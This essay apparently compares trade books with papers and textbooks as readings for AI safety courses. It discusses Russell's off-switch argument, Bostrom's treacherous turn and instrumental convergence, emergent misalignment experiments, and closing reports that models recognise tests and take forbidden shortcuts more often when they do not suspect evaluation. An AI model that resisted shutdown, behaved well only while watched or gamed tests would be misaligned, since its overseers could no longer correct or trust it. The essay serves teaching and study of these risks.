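For some other topics, this instructor assigned short pieces that directly opposed each other, such as "AI Art is Theft" and "There's No Moral Objection to AI Art". The book was the only reading on existential risk. Students did get some contrast from a separate topic, the long-term benefits of AI, which included optimistic essays by Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen. The instructor marked Andreessen's essay "good as foil".

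Students in *Technology, Power and Politics* (2026), a sociology course at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania, took turns introducing the readings. Their posts in Bucknell's *student writing* (2026) cover Chapters 3 to 6 of the book, but the course may have assigned the whole book.

### A short article in place of the book

Some instructors go further and replace the chapter with something shorter by the same author. Benjamin Kuipers's course on ethics for AI and robotics at the University of Michigan spends one of its 27 classes on AI safety and existential threats. For that class, *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (Kuipers, 2026) requires an essay on the singularity by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and a 2019 magazine article by Russell. It lists Russell's book *Human Compatible* under "Other Valuable Readings". Students have to comment online on the required pieces before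 class, and probably few of them go on to read the book.

Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* condenses one chapter of *Human Compatible* into about ten minutes' reading. He states the danger in a paragraph and spends most of the article answering people who dismiss it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared worrying about this danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, yet humans still control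 whether chimpanzees survive.

The article is free online and short, which suits a course with 26 other classes to fill. Students get Russell's own reasoning instead of a lecturer's summary. They also read about half a dozen named opponents, which gives them something to argue about.

But Russell's opponents appear only in the sentences he chose to rebut, so a student who wants to know why the roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees will have to read Brooks's own work. The article also leaves out the solution Russell proposes in the book's later chapters and the book's explanation of intelligence and AI, which the Physics Today review *can artificial superintelligence match its hype* calls thorough.

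At the University of Chicago, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans also chose the article for their 2024 course on threats to civilisation. They gave AI one session of nearly three hours, with the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as guest. In *Are We Doomed?*, Holz and Evans (2024) describe the article as a summary of Chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*. They require it along with a paper by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others on managing AI risks, and a web page from the Center for AI Safety. The optional readings include a later paper by Russell, which they describe as a summary of the book's main argument.

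Another optional reading was the prelude to *Life 3.0*, which students could read on the course website without buying the book. The prelude is a short story about a team that secretly builds a superintelligent AI and uses it to take over the world. It makes a lively start to a discussion, but students who read only the prelude could mistake the story for Tegmark's prediction and miss the many possible futures he compares later in the book.

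### Premises and conclusions

The main danger of an excerpt is that it can separate a premise from the conclusion that depends on it. In his article, for example, Russell answers the objection that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. He replies that a machine pursuing an objective will fail if someone switches it off. A superintelligent machine would know this and take steps in advance to prevent the shutdown, even if it had no wish to stay alive.

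This reasoning assumes that the machine has a fixed objective, which Russell calls the standard model of AI. He drops this assumption in the later chapters of *Human Compatible*. A machine that is uncertain about what people want can infer, when a person reaches for the switch, that it may be about to do something the person would dislike. It then has a reason to let the person switch it off. Russell's full view is therefore that the off switch fails under the standard model but could work with this kind of machine.

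Russell wrote the book largely to show how people could build a superintelligent machine that they can switch off. In the article, he says that the standard model must be replaced but not what should replace it, so a student who reads only the article could easily conclude that he thinks nobody could ever switch off such a machine.

The excerpt also gives less support for the premise on which the rest of the argument depends. Russell says in the first paragraph that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, and his main example is social media algorithms that manipulate users to get more clicks. He argues for this at greater length in Chapter 5 of the book. Students who doubt the claim will find little in the article to change their minds.

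Both courses offered a partial remedy. Michigan students read "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" in the 26th class, 17 classes after they read Russell's article. The paper, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, supports his premise by comparing giving an AI an objective to writing a contract that can't cover every circumstance. At Chicago, Russell's solution was in the optional paper, and Holz and Evans could have solved most of the problem by requiring it. An instructor has to know the whole book to notice a gap like this, so assigning chapters saves students more work than it saves the instructor.

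## The case for papers and textbooks instead

Even well-chosen chapters have no exercises and seldom show students how to check what they read. Students can discuss whether they find Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training gives AI systems aims nobody chose convincing. Those who can program a little can also train a small language model to behave badly in one area and measure whether it starts behaving badly in others.

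The most serious objection to trade books is that a student can finish one, state its argument well, and still not know how to check whether a premise is true. Research papers make this checking possible because they usually describe the method, including which model the researchers used, what data they trained it on and how they scored the results. An instructor can also replace a paper with a newer one a week before class.

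The public reading lists for AI safety courses at Harvard, UMass Amherst, Princeton and Stanford include no trade books. The instructors do not explain this on their course pages, so most of the case for papers and textbooks has to be inferred from what they ask students to do.

### Harvard, autumn 2025

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he required applicants to replicate a variant of a recent result called emergent misalignment over the summer, and offered up to $40 towards their computing costs. The interest form drew 274 responses, and about 70 students took the course.

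In their write-up of the first class, Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang explain that Betley and colleagues had found that a language model trained on insecure computer code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect in much smaller models, using other harmful data such as risky financial advice. Small models take little compute to train, so students could repeat the experiment.

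At the first class another student, Valerio Pepe, presented a follow-up on whether training a model to give good answers in one area would improve its answers in another. He started with 50 questions on bioethics, expanded them to 6,000 by varying the wording, and had a small model answer them with instructions to apply four standard ethical principles. He then trained the same model on those answers, without the instructions, and tested it on environmental policy. Its alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4.

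Pepe also trained the model on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary prompts. This time the score rose from 76.6 to about 87.9, though the test questions were different and the judge was a stronger model. The larger gain makes the bioethics result harder to interpret. The model had written the bioethics answers too, so training it on its own writing may help whatever the subject. Testing this would require giving the model trained on ordinary prompts the same environmental questions, with the same judge. Students can learn to notice missing comparisons like this by running experiments, but they would get little practice from any of the five trade books.

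The class met once a week for nearly three hours. The syllabus, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), lists several papers to read before class for most of the early topics. Students commented on them in Perusall, a website for annotating texts together. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written partway through the semester, Barak reports that this worked well. Many students, though not all, left substantial comments, and he used them to see what confused people before he lectured. He was also pleased with the short experiments that groups of students presented in class, including the failed ones, since researchers rarely hear about each other's failed experiments.

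A trade book could not keep up with the material in Barak's course. One student wrote in the official course evaluation (Harvard, 2025) that Barak sometimes chose papers published that same week. The course has also changed from year to year. In 2025 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave a guest lecture on how people attack AI systems. When he returned in September 2026, he spoke about what AI systems can do in cybersecurity, according to Barak (2026).

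In Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), students recreated one of five suggested papers for the midterm assignment and added a small change, such as trying a different model. For the final assignment, most worked in groups of two to four on a poster and a paper of five to ten pages. They produced about 23 projects, including one by Chooi, Wang and two classmates on subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a hidden trait, such as a liking for owls, from another model's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers.

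The head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, gives the fullest account of how this went in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Rinberg thinks replication makes a good assignment because recreating a paper's main figure is hard but checking the result is easy. He also considers it useful research because many AI safety papers report that something worked once but don't establish when it stops working. He worried that AI tools might eventually make such assignments too easy. Agents have since improved a great deal, so a plain replication probably tests students less now than it did in 2025.

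The reading went less well. Rinberg describes it as "lightly enforced" and would enforce it a bit more next time. One student advised Barak to assign excerpts, because people start skimming early when they see more than 150 pages. Another put the workload at one or two hours in most weeks, which is too little time to read 150 pages of research closely. The average in Harvard's evaluation was higher, at about five and a half hours. Students still rated the course materials 4.41 out of 5, above the department average of 4.13, but this doesn't show how much they read. The course is therefore good evidence for learning through experiments but weaker evidence for assigning a long list of papers.

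Papers did not guarantee a critical discussion either. One student complained that the course took the AI industry's safety work "as gospel" and that posting recordings of nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. Most respondents said they felt comfortable expressing their views, but Rinberg also found fairly strong demand for more time to question the guest speakers. In the syllabus, Barak had acknowledged his own conflict of interest, and he invited speakers from several of OpenAI's competitors. A reading list by many authors can still favor one view if most of them work for similar companies.

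The course also took a lot of staff time and some money. Barak had four teaching assistants and offered groups about $50 for the midterm project and up to $500 for the final one, though most groups spent much less. An instructor teaching 70 students alone could assign the same papers but would struggle to supervise 23 research projects.

### UMass, Princeton and Stanford

Scott Niekum's course at UMass Amherst takes a much stricter approach to reading than Harvard's. In spring 2026 it had no textbook. Students usually had two readings for each class and submitted a critique of each the night before. According to UMass' *CS 690S* (2026), they had to summarise the paper, explain how it differed from earlier work, give one strength and one weakness, raise a question, and suggest a follow-up study. Niekum let students use AI for everything except frequent short quizzes in class, which checked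 whether they knew the readings and homework. The critiques, quizzes and programming homework each counted for 20% of the grade, and a final project for the other 40%.

Peter Henderson built his spring 2025 Princeton seminar, *COS 598A*, around debates. One student presents a paper, two defend it as if recommending it to a conference, and two criticise it. The critics have to say which experiments are missing, not just call the existing ones weak. The audience scores the paper before and after the debate, which shows whether anyone changed their mind. Zhang, recommending the course online, wrote that the debates were quite good at getting people to engage more deeply. A teacher could hold the same debate about a chapter of Bostrom, though the critics would have fewer experiments to examine.

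Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is closer in subject to the trade books. It covers only future superintelligence, and its instructors write their own notes and emphasize stating ideas formally. One of the papers they use, "The Off-Switch Game", states Russell's argument about switching off an uncertain machine mathematically. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the switch. If U is the action's value to the person, acting at once is worth the average of U and switching off is worth zero. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which can't be lower than either alternative.

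Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average, and waiting is worth 9. But if the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. Once e exceeds 2/11, about 18%, the machine does better by ignoring the person. Working through the game with different numbers shows how much the argument depends on people making good decisions. Russell also explains the game in *Human Compatible*, but he doesn't set readers this exercise.

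### Who can take these courses

Students need some preparation to do this work, and the choice between trade books and papers seems to depend largely on what instructors can expect them to know already.

| Course | Expected preparation | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chattanooga (Rollins's design) | None; open to any subject | Trade books |
| Virginia, 2018 | None; open to any department | Trade books and other readings |
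| Queens College, 2023 | No knowledge of AI | Excerpts, papers and videos |
| Princeton, 2025 | None stated, but an "advanced seminar" | Papers |
| Harvard, 2025 | Machine learning, probability, proofs and Python; entry assignment | Papers and essays |
| UMass, 2026 | Graduate-level machine learning, mathematics and programming strongly recommended | Papers |
| Stanford | A graduate machine learning course and a course on agents recommended | Course notes and papers |

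Instructors can start with recent experiments if their students already understand neural networks, but students of history or nursing need the instructor or the text to explain the technology first. Comparing trade books with papers and textbooks is therefore partly unfair to the trade books. According to Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S*, UMass has restricted its course to graduate students in computer science, so its reading list is weak evidence of what would suit first-years.

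Preparation doesn't explain every case. Holz and Evans had only one session for AI at Chicago, which left no time for a book. The Harvard students also disagreed about how much they had needed to know. One told Harvard that students needed strong programming and mathematics to truly understand the readings. Another said that some Python was enough, since Barak encouraged them to use AI, and a third thought almost any background would do because the course used no "real math". About half the students were experienced undergraduates, but Rinberg doubted that the course would have worked as well if it had been an undergraduate course, because it relied on people who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades.

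### A textbook for beginners

A teacher whose students have no technical background can still choose a textbook. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, says readers of his *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) need not have studied AI or philosophy and can skip the few formulas without losing the main points. The book's eight chapters run to nearly 500 pages and cover engineering, economics and international relations as well as AI. The book is free online.

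The textbook comes with slides, videos, quizzes and discussion questions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) describes a free online course based on it, with nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by a four-week project. By June 2025 the organisation had taught more than 500 students this way, according to Smith's *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (2025). But textbooks also become dated, and the book's website now also points readers to a shorter, more up-to-date course on Coursera, a commercial teaching platform.

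Hendrycks's treatment of power shows how a textbook can differ from a trade book. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for Bostrom's point that most goals would give an AI reason to gain power. Hendrycks spends about ten pages on it and begins by asking what power is. One of his definitions is an agent's expected effect on the world:

Power(π, s) = E[ Σ γᵗ |I(sₜ)| ]

Here π is the agent's way of behaving, s is the situation it starts in, and I(sₜ) is its impact at time t. The factor γ, normally below 1, makes later effects count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen. If γ is 0.9, an agent with an impact of 10 in each of three periods has a power of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. An agent with the same resources but only an even chance of acting at all would have half that power. The vertical bars make help and harm count equally, so a high score doesn't by itself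 mean an agent is dangerous.

Hendrycks then points out that if power means the ability to achieve many goals, it is almost true by definition that power is useful. The harder question is when seeking it is worthwhile. A robot sent to fetch milk quickly would waste time by getting rich first. An agent that grabs power may provoke others to unite against it, and some agents' values would rule out the necessary means. Drawing on a theory of international relations, Hendrycks says the pressure to seek power would be strong when AIs want to survive, have no authority to protect them, can be harmed, plan rationally over long periods, and are unsure of each other's intentions. He says these conditions may not always hold and suggests ways to weaken them, but still concludes that power-seeking AI could permanently disempower humanity.

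Yudkowsky and Soares cover the same topic in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AIs to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all stop for fuel. Then they ask readers to imagine being a new superintelligence, which might hide a copy of itself in a solar-powered trailer in the desert or build factories that spread across the sea floor. They accept that an AI could care deeply about people, but think the result will probably be dire if developers race to build AIs that don't.

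Yudkowsky and Soares's account is more vivid and memorable than the textbook's, but they write much less about when an AI would not seek power. They also answer some of Hendrycks's points. The superintelligence they describe has many open-ended goals, including some that no amount of resources would satisfy, so the milk robot is a poor counterexample. They add in a note that a group of superintelligences that had agreed to share the available resources would not want to share them with newcomers. Hendrycks suggests that AIs might limit each other's power, but in these pages he doesn't ask whether that would protect people. A class that read both texts could argue about what goals future AIs will have and whether a balance of power among them would leave anything for humans.

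The exercises in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* are less impressive than its chapters. One question in *Rogue AIs* covers why an AI might seek power, and students can reveal the answer by clicking a button. The questions in *Alignment*, which has the longer discussion, cover deception and one assumption of international relations theory. None of them covers why an AI might not seek power, so a student could answer them all and miss the best part of the section. An essay on the milk robot would be a better assignment.

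A textbook can also have a stance. Hendrycks says he concentrates on new and severe risks because others have already covered present harms such as misinformation and loss of privacy. In an endorsement printed in the book, Barak calls it the most comprehensive case that AI raises catastrophic risks, and recommends it even to readers who disagree with some of the arguments.

### What defenders of trade books can reply

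A beginner may not see why anyone should study these problems. At UMass, "AI risks" was the subject of the 20th of 26 class meetings, after weeks on how machines learn from human behaviour and feedback. That order suits graduate students who have already chosen the subject, but a first-year might spend two months not knowing what the methods were for. The Stanford instructors begin their course description with a newcomer's questions, such as why people couldn't just switch off a misbehaving AI, but they recommend that students take a graduate course in machine learning first.

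The Center for AI Safety noticed a similar problem when it created an earlier course for machine learning students. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, it said most existing materials assumed readers who were already unusually open to the idea of existential risk, whereas trade books have to interest people who are not. Siwek, one of the students who wrote up Barak's first class, had read *The Alignment Problem* over the summer and says it sparked the interest that led to the course. One student's account can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a trade book can prepare someone for a course built on papers.

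Barak's course was for technical students, but it began with persuasive writing on the basic question. For the first class, students read "AI as Normal Technology", in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly and that people can manage it much like electricity, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself and soon exceeds human abilities. Both are long pieces of argument for a wide audience rather than research papers reporting experiments. They are much like trade books, but free, recent and easy to contrast with each other. Students asked why *AI 2027* was so specific and whether society would adopt new technology that fast.

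Defenders can also say that a list of papers has no single thread, which is one of Lens Academy's reasons for preferring a book. Before the Harvard course began, Barak's *Call for suggestions* listed a wide range of dangers he hoped to cover, from malfunction and misuse to arms races, along with lessons from fields such as aviation and drug safety. He later called the course a "tasting menu" and admitted that it could not cover any topic in depth. He tried to connect each lecture to what students had already seen, and taught some classes himself so that the course would not become a series of guests giving their usual talks. A book's author has already connected the topics, which matters most to a teacher new to the subject.

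Darren McKee gave a similar reason for writing *Uncontrollable*, another trade book on AI risk. In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, he said there were plenty of useful articles, blogs and podcasts, but no up-to-date book that introduced the whole subject. Hendrycks's free textbook has since filled part of that gap, so a teacher who wants a connected introduction no longer has to assign a trade book. The textbook is longer than most trade books, though, and students who don't yet care about the subject may be less willing to finish it.

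## How well Superintelligence and Life 3.0 have aged

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues mostly about what any very capable machine would do, however people built it. Tegmark devotes much of *Life 3.0* to what sort of future people want. Those parts have aged better than the passages on how AI worked or would soon work.

### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

Bostrom starts with the ways something much smarter than humans might arise. He thinks AI is the most plausible route, but he also considers whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software), genetic enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better-organised networks of people and machines. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, recommends these chapters to newcomers and quotes Bostrom's cautious view that human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance"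 of arriving by mid-century and could come considerably sooner or much later. Many readers in 2014 found this estimate far-fetched, but it now looks rather conservative.

*Superintelligence 5*, from researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, covers his three forms of superintelligence. One does what a human mind does, but faster. Another combines many smaller minds, and a third can do intellectual work that humans can't at any speed. Bostrom expects computers to have large advantages over brains because their components work about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Their owners can also copy and edit their software.

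Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to control the world. Whether anyone gets one depends on how long the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence takes compared with the gap between rivals. Suppose one company is six months ahead. If the jump takes a week, the leader finishes before its rival has started. If it takes ten years, the leader is only a twentieth of the way through when the rival starts, and the rival can probably respond. Bostrom thinks people should take a fast or moderate takeoff seriously, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

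The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning one a system pursues for its own sake. Brundage's example is an agent as intelligent as Einstein that spends its life counting the blades of grass in a yard. That would be bizarre in a person, but it involves no contradiction. Bostrom means only that high intelligence would not by itself correct a strange goal, though students often take the thesis as a prediction that machines will have strange goals.

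Hendrycks's discussion of instrumental convergence concentrates on power. Bostrom lists five intermediate goals that would help achieve very different final goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Keeping one's goals unchanged is the least obvious. If someone changed the grass counter's goal to counting pebbles, it would stop counting grass, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

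Bostrom then argues that a machine's good behaviour would not show that it is safe. A machine with harmful goals would do best to cooperate while people could still switch it off or retrain it, and to act on those goals only once nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. It is the part of his argument that matters most to anyone who tests AI systems, because a dangerous machine that knew people could still stop it might pass the same tests as a safe one.

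### The growth relation

In Chapter 4 Bostrom reduces the question of speed to one relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, the rate at which an AI system improves is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do all the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and spend. Bostrom expects a crossover point after which the system does most of the work on itself, so that each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

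The system's intelligence is I, time is t, and dI/dt is the rate at which I changes. We assume that I starts at 1, in arbitrary units, and that the effort equals I because the system is doing its own research.

If recalcitrance stays at 1, then dI/dt = I, so I = eᵗ, which is about 2.5 at time 0.9. This is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. The level doubles every 0.69 units of time and never becomes infinite.

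If each improvement also makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance is 1/I, then dividing I by 1/I gives dI/dt = I². This means 1/I starts at 1 and falls steadily by 1 per unit of time, so 1/I = 1 − t and I = 1/(1 − t). The level is 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it grows without limit as time approaches 1.

Bostrom's critics mostly think improvement gets harder as a system becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for this difficulty, rises in step with intelligence (I), then dI/dt = 1 and intelligence grows linearly.

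| Recalcitrance | Growth rule | Level at 0.5 | Level at 0.9 | Level at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with I | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Constant | dI/dt = I | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Falls as I rises | dI/dt = I² | 2 | 10 | 100 |

All three systems start at the same level and speed, and halfway to time 1 they are still fairly close together. At that point, an outside observer with noisy measurements would struggle to tell which curve a system was following.

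A class should spell out the assumptions behind these calculations. They treat intelligence as a single number, though a system can improve a great deal at programming and hardly at all at judging people. They leave out human researchers, assume that chips, electricity and time for experiments never run out, and apply one rule throughout. The infinite value in the last row means that the rule must fail before time 1, since nothing physical can grow without limit. Intelligence also has no natural unit. If students measured it by its logarithm, the exponential curve would become a straight line, though the I² curve would still reach infinity at time 1.

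The idea appeared before the book, in a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky that Goertzel (2015) quotes in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. Yudkowsky imagined AIs doing the research that makes computers faster. Computer speed would double after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He estimated that computers would match the raw processing power of the brain in 2021. If AIs had equaled human researchers that year, the process would have finished in 2025. The essay, parts of which he has since repudiated, is a good warning against using an equation like this to predict dates.

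### Is improvement getting harder?

Early readers who took Bostrom seriously still doubted the fast takeoff. Brundage thinks the book refutes the assumption that people can ignore the risks of superintelligence, but he says it "hardly settles" how quickly intelligence would grow. He reports three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate tasks, so there is no single thing to improve and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Grace found little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that AI might hit a wall of complexity, which might also explain why whales have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Bengio later co-wrote the paper on managing AI risks that Holz and Evans assigned at Chicago,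 but worrying about those risks is consistent with his earlier suggestion.

Grace gives more of her reasoning in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014), where she says the case for expecting faster rather than slower takeoffs is weak. Bostrom had pointed to stores of unused hardware and written material that a new AI could draw on at once. Grace replied that people had probably used these up already, and that each could give only a single boost. She seems to have been too pessimistic about written material, since developers later got large gains from training language models on an enormous amount of text. But her objection that each store could give only one boost still holds, and she made a good point that the argument has to depend on a huge increase in effort.

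One member of her reading group disputed the idea that more minds produce more discoveries. This member estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total progress stayed flat. The member blamed organisation, because scientists can't read or absorb most of what other scientists produce. Another reader thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist agreed, saying that experiments on graphene went from simple to extremely difficult within a few years. The physicist also asked whether anyone believed science would move as fast today with as few scientists as in the 1700s. A superintelligence with a perfect memory might solve the organisational problem, but it would still face harder experiments.

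The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest later case of this kind in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", where he argues that Bostrom gives too little reason to expect the sustained acceleration his argument needs. Thorstad's best-known evidence is that engineers kept doubling the density of computer chips for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that growth tends to stall at whichever input is scarcest.

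Bostrom's defenders can accept the chip figures and still dispute the conclusion. The doublings continued because the industry kept adding researchers, and if AI does the research, a company can add researchers by running more copies. Even if recalcitrance rises with I, growth is still exponential if effort rises with I². The question is then whether effort or recalcitrance rises faster, which a philosophy class can't settle by reasoning alone.

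### What METR found at Anthropic

Some evidence finally came from inside a company in 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

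METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025.

Lorica says METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers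 go faster. Students therefore can't check the central finding the way they could replicate a paper in Barak's course.

In Bostrom's relation, a doubled rate means that effort divided by recalcitrance has doubled, but the rate alone doesn't show which of the two changed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than before and the other two slightly stronger. He points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up must explain it another way, for instance by concluding that AI has become easier to improve.

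Davidson mainly doubts the second link. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a million brilliant assistants sharing too few chips might spend most of their time waiting. METR's result counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will eventually cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". In contrast, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

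METR has reported one doubling of speed, which fits both readings. On the exponential curve in the table, speed doubles every 0.69 units of time. On the steeper curve, it doubles at times 0.29, 0.50 and 0.65, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Telling the curves apart would take several doublings measured in the same way.

Hanson's objection also still holds. METR measured how fast one company was progressing, not whether its lead over rivals was growing. If AI speeds up every leading company equally, the speedup wouldn't give any of them a decisive strategic advantage, although a six-month lead would be worth more than it used to be.

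In 2014, Bostrom had to argue about the crossover point almost entirely by analogy. Students can now compare his reasoning with a measurement, though an imprecise one.

### What deep learning left behind

Teachers need to correct the picture of the machine in Chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom often describes the first dangerous machine as a seed AI, a program that understands its own workings well enough to rewrite them. His readers tend to picture a few gifted programmers writing a compact program that then edits itself. At Anthropic, by contrast, thousands of people and many copies of existing models write software, run experiments and train successors. The growth relation can still describe this process if the "system" is the whole company and its models, which is how METR studied it.

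Bostrom's discussion of brain emulation has aged worse. He treats it as a serious competitor to AI in Chapter 2, and near the end he considers whether speeding up emulation research would make the world safer. Brundage notes that Bostrom reaches no strong conclusion. Nobody has emulated a human brain since then, but language models have arrived. An instructor could drop these pages without damaging the main argument.

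Bostrom's treatment of goals is harder to judge. He writes at length about programmers specifying a final goal, and many examples in this literature resemble stories about genies. Brundage repeats one from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Students who use chatbots every day may find this silly, because a chatbot can explain why nobody would want it. Bostrom anticipated that objection and says a superintelligence might understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

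Developers don't write down a deep learning system's goal, so the worry has shifted from careless wording to what the system learns in training. A class that discusses only the heroin-drip example will probably miss this.

Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI, raised a related complaint in 2015. He agreed with Bostrom on several points that most AI researchers then rejected, including that human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence within years rather than decades. But he thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky talked as if they had shown that disaster was likely, when their arguments showed only that it was possible. He also thought they had mistaken a problem with the reward-maximising machines in their examples for a problem with all AI. He preferred to think of intelligence as open-ended and developing together with its surroundings.

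The first charge is a fair criticism of how people often summarise the book. But the title of Chapter 8 is a question ("Is the default outcome doom?"), and even a modest chance of extinction would justify the research Bostrom asks for, so his case doesn't depend on the stronger claim that Goertzel says he fails to prove. The charge matters more for Yudkowsky and Soares, who do claim that disaster is close to certain.

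The second charge looked stronger around 2020 than it does now. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, and it was hard to see what such a system would be maximising. Developers have since gone back to using rewards, training agents on long tasks that a computer can score. Training an agent with rewards doesn't prove that it wants them, but a student can no longer dismiss Bostrom on the grounds that nobody trains AI with rewards.

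The orthogonality thesis does not depend on how AI is built, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that pursue goals over a long period, and current AI agents are closer to that than anything available in 2014. Bostrom's policy advice has not dated much either, mainly because it was so general. Under his principle of differential technological development, society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with and complained that Bostrom didn't specify which technologies to slow down or speed up, or how to do it.

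### Models that suspect a test

The treacherous turn was speculation in 2014, when no AI system could have recognised that someone was testing it. On 2 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, part of the British government, published its findings on whether people can still monitor AI agents. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

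Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose a class thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe one always passes. If an unsafe model would fail 80% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If an unsafe model can recognise the test and fails only 5% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only about 51%.

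A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from a few days' work with Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial setting that made cheating easy. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the instructions describing the setting as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one setting.

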